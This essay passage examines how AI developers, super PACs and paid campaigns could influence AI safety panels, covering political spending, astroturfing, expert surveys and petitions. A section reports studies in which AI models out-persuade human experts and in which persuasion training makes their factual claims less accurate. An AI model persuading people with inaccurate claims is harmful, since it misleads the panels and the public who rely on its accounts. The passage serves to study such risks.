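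David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from California's AI safety law, and that a company trying to shut out competitors would want the law to burden them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a message quoted in Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

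When a developer warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. An executive may see the commercial advantage in this and still sincerely believe the warning. A panel should therefore treat a developer's statements about distant risks much as it treats the developer's reassurances, and ask for the test results behind both.

### Paid advocacy in 2025 and 2026

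AI developers' political spending shows that they do not all want the same policy. In the United States, super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors, while "dark money" groups can keep their donors secret. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. That total seems to combine opposing sides, because it counts money from both Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

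The largest industry-friendly network is built around the super PAC Leading the Future. The other main network, Public First, campaigns for AI safeguards. The spending figures in the table run to about June 2026 and come from the newsletter Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. The details of Public First's donors come from its *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

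| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy it supports | A light, industry-friendly federal framework | Safeguards and more openness from AI companies |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI firm Perplexity, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, Anthropic's Jan Leike and others |
| Secret donors | Build American AI, its advocacy arm, need not name its donors | At least $5.5 million passed to super PACs from unnamed donors |
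| Spending in the primaries | More than $22 million | More than $13 million |

Anthropic's $20 million came on the condition that Public First not use it to influence federal elections. Public First declined to discuss its secret donors, although it lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. Cohen, who had openly given $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

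OpenAI's connection with Leading the Future is disputed. The Brockmans gave the super PAC $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal donation. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, listed OpenAI among four organisations that funded him. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any of its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had been consulted when the super PAC was set up but was no longer involved. Leamer's message is evidence of how he saw the arrangement, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI made a payment.

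Many of the campaign advertisements funded by AI super PACs have little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement in Utah praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while one in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements can win a legislator's goodwill without changing anybody's view of AI. That legislator may later help decide who sits on a safety panel and who pays the auditors.

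Other spending goes towards creating an appearance of public support. Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or about a dollar a name. The names may belong to real people who agree with the message, but an official who used such lists to measure public support for releasing a system would partly be measuring advertising budgets.

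Build American AI's contractors also offered social media influencers deals such as $5,000 a video for messages about the danger of Chinese AI, as Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* after receiving an offer herself. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers who were "likely" paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, usually without disclosing the payment. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the industry. Much of its evidence consists of patterns in the posts, though one post openly named Build American AI.

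Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent messages. If Lorenz and Johnston are right about who ran "John Doomer", someone was inventing an opponent who would make AI's critics look bad. A promoter could do the same to a safety panel by submitting absurd objections under invented names, so that the panel gave less weight to serious ones.

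In another case, the supporters were real. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse its policy proposals. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition. Organisers at the child-safety organisations said nobody had told them of the connection, and at least two organisations withdrew once they learned of it. They may have agreed with some of the proposals, but a legislator would have taken their endorsements as independent of the company.

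Experts can have undisclosed backing too. Before he joined Build American AI, Leamer was executive director of the Digital First Project, and congressional committees and the White House quoted him in that role. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Digital First was not a legal entity. Leamer said it was a project of American Resolve, a registered nonprofit with undisclosed donors. In 2022 and 2023, over 75 percent of American Resolve's spending went to the political consultancy where Leamer had been a vice president, though none of this proves that anyone told him what to say.

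Congress can also create the problem by not asking experts about their industry ties. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that more than two thirds of the academics at an AI roundtable organised by Representative Ro Khanna had ties to large technology companies. Khanna had presented the meeting as a chance to hear from academics instead of company leaders, and he did not disclose the ties.

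### Petitions and surveys as measures of agreement

A panel that wanted expert opinion from people who weren't paid to give it might turn to signed statements. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's single sentence of May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, which disproves any claim that no serious expert is worried. But a list of signatures doesn't show what share of experts agree, because it leaves out how many saw the statement and declined to sign. The tobacco industry's booklet of 36 skeptical scientists had the same flaw.

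Short statements also attract people who disagree about nearly everything else. Two people who put the chance of extinction at one percent and ninety percent could both sign the sentence, yet they might vote differently on whether to release a particular model. Organisers also have to check the names. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause at first listed people who had never signed it.

Surveys do record how many people were asked. The largest one on AI risk, which the research project AI Impacts carried out in 2023, invited authors from six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 percent. Scher and colleagues cited this survey as evidence of a broad consensus. They reported that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, which was the lowest result from several versions of the question. The highest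 was 51 percent. Asked about AI in general, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent, even though this narrower scenario can't be more likely.

The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, a result of 38 percent would mean only about 23 percent of those invited were worried. If they were half as likely to reply, the true figure would be about 55 percent. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by saying little about the topic in its invitations. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in AI Impacts' field, has also funded the project. However, the survey's wording and results are public, so critics can check the questions for bias.

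Who is asked can matter more than how the question is worded. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, put it at about 0.4 percent. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which regards AI as a leading threat, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts may have given higher estimates because they knew more about AI, or the movement may have attracted people who were already worried. A promoter and a blocker could each quote accurate numbers from the group that suited them.

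A survey used to support a safety verdict would have to cover one system and one use, because general worry about AI is weak evidence of whether a given model is safe. Someone other than the people promoting the system or trying to block it should write the question and draw the sample before the evidence comes in. A small random sample in which nearly everyone replied would be more useful than responses from thousands of volunteers.

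### AI systems as persuaders

An interested party could also use AI to influence experts directly. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better test of persuasion than asking people whether they have changed their minds.

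An earlier 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests how such systems persuade. They had 76,977 people discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their arguments with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

None of these experiments involved a safety panel. Experts on a panel may spot false claims that would persuade a member of the public, and they have weeks to check the evidence and can point out errors their colleagues missed. But plausible technical claims take a long time to check, and a rich party could cheaply produce thousands of pages of them. To measure the danger, researchers could give expert panels a test case with planted flaws, let an AI system argue for clearance or refusal before some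 of the panels, and count the wrong verdicts.

Panels might create this problem themselves by using AI to summarise long safety files. If the summary came from the developer's own model, the developer would have some influence over what members read first. A panel could have models from several companies summarise the same file, though models trained on similar data may leave out the same things.

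### The missing case

Nobody has yet shown that a campaign falsified an AI safety verdict, but formal verdicts are still rare. The lack of a known case is also weak evidence of honesty, because the tobacco companies' conduct became clear only after courts opened their files. To prove such a case, an investigator would need to know what the evidence supported at the time, what the interested party did, and how that changed the panel's conclusion. Developers hold most of the test results, and campaign groups and donors hold their own correspondence. To make such an investigation possible, a certifier would have to require all of them, before the first verdict, to keep their records.
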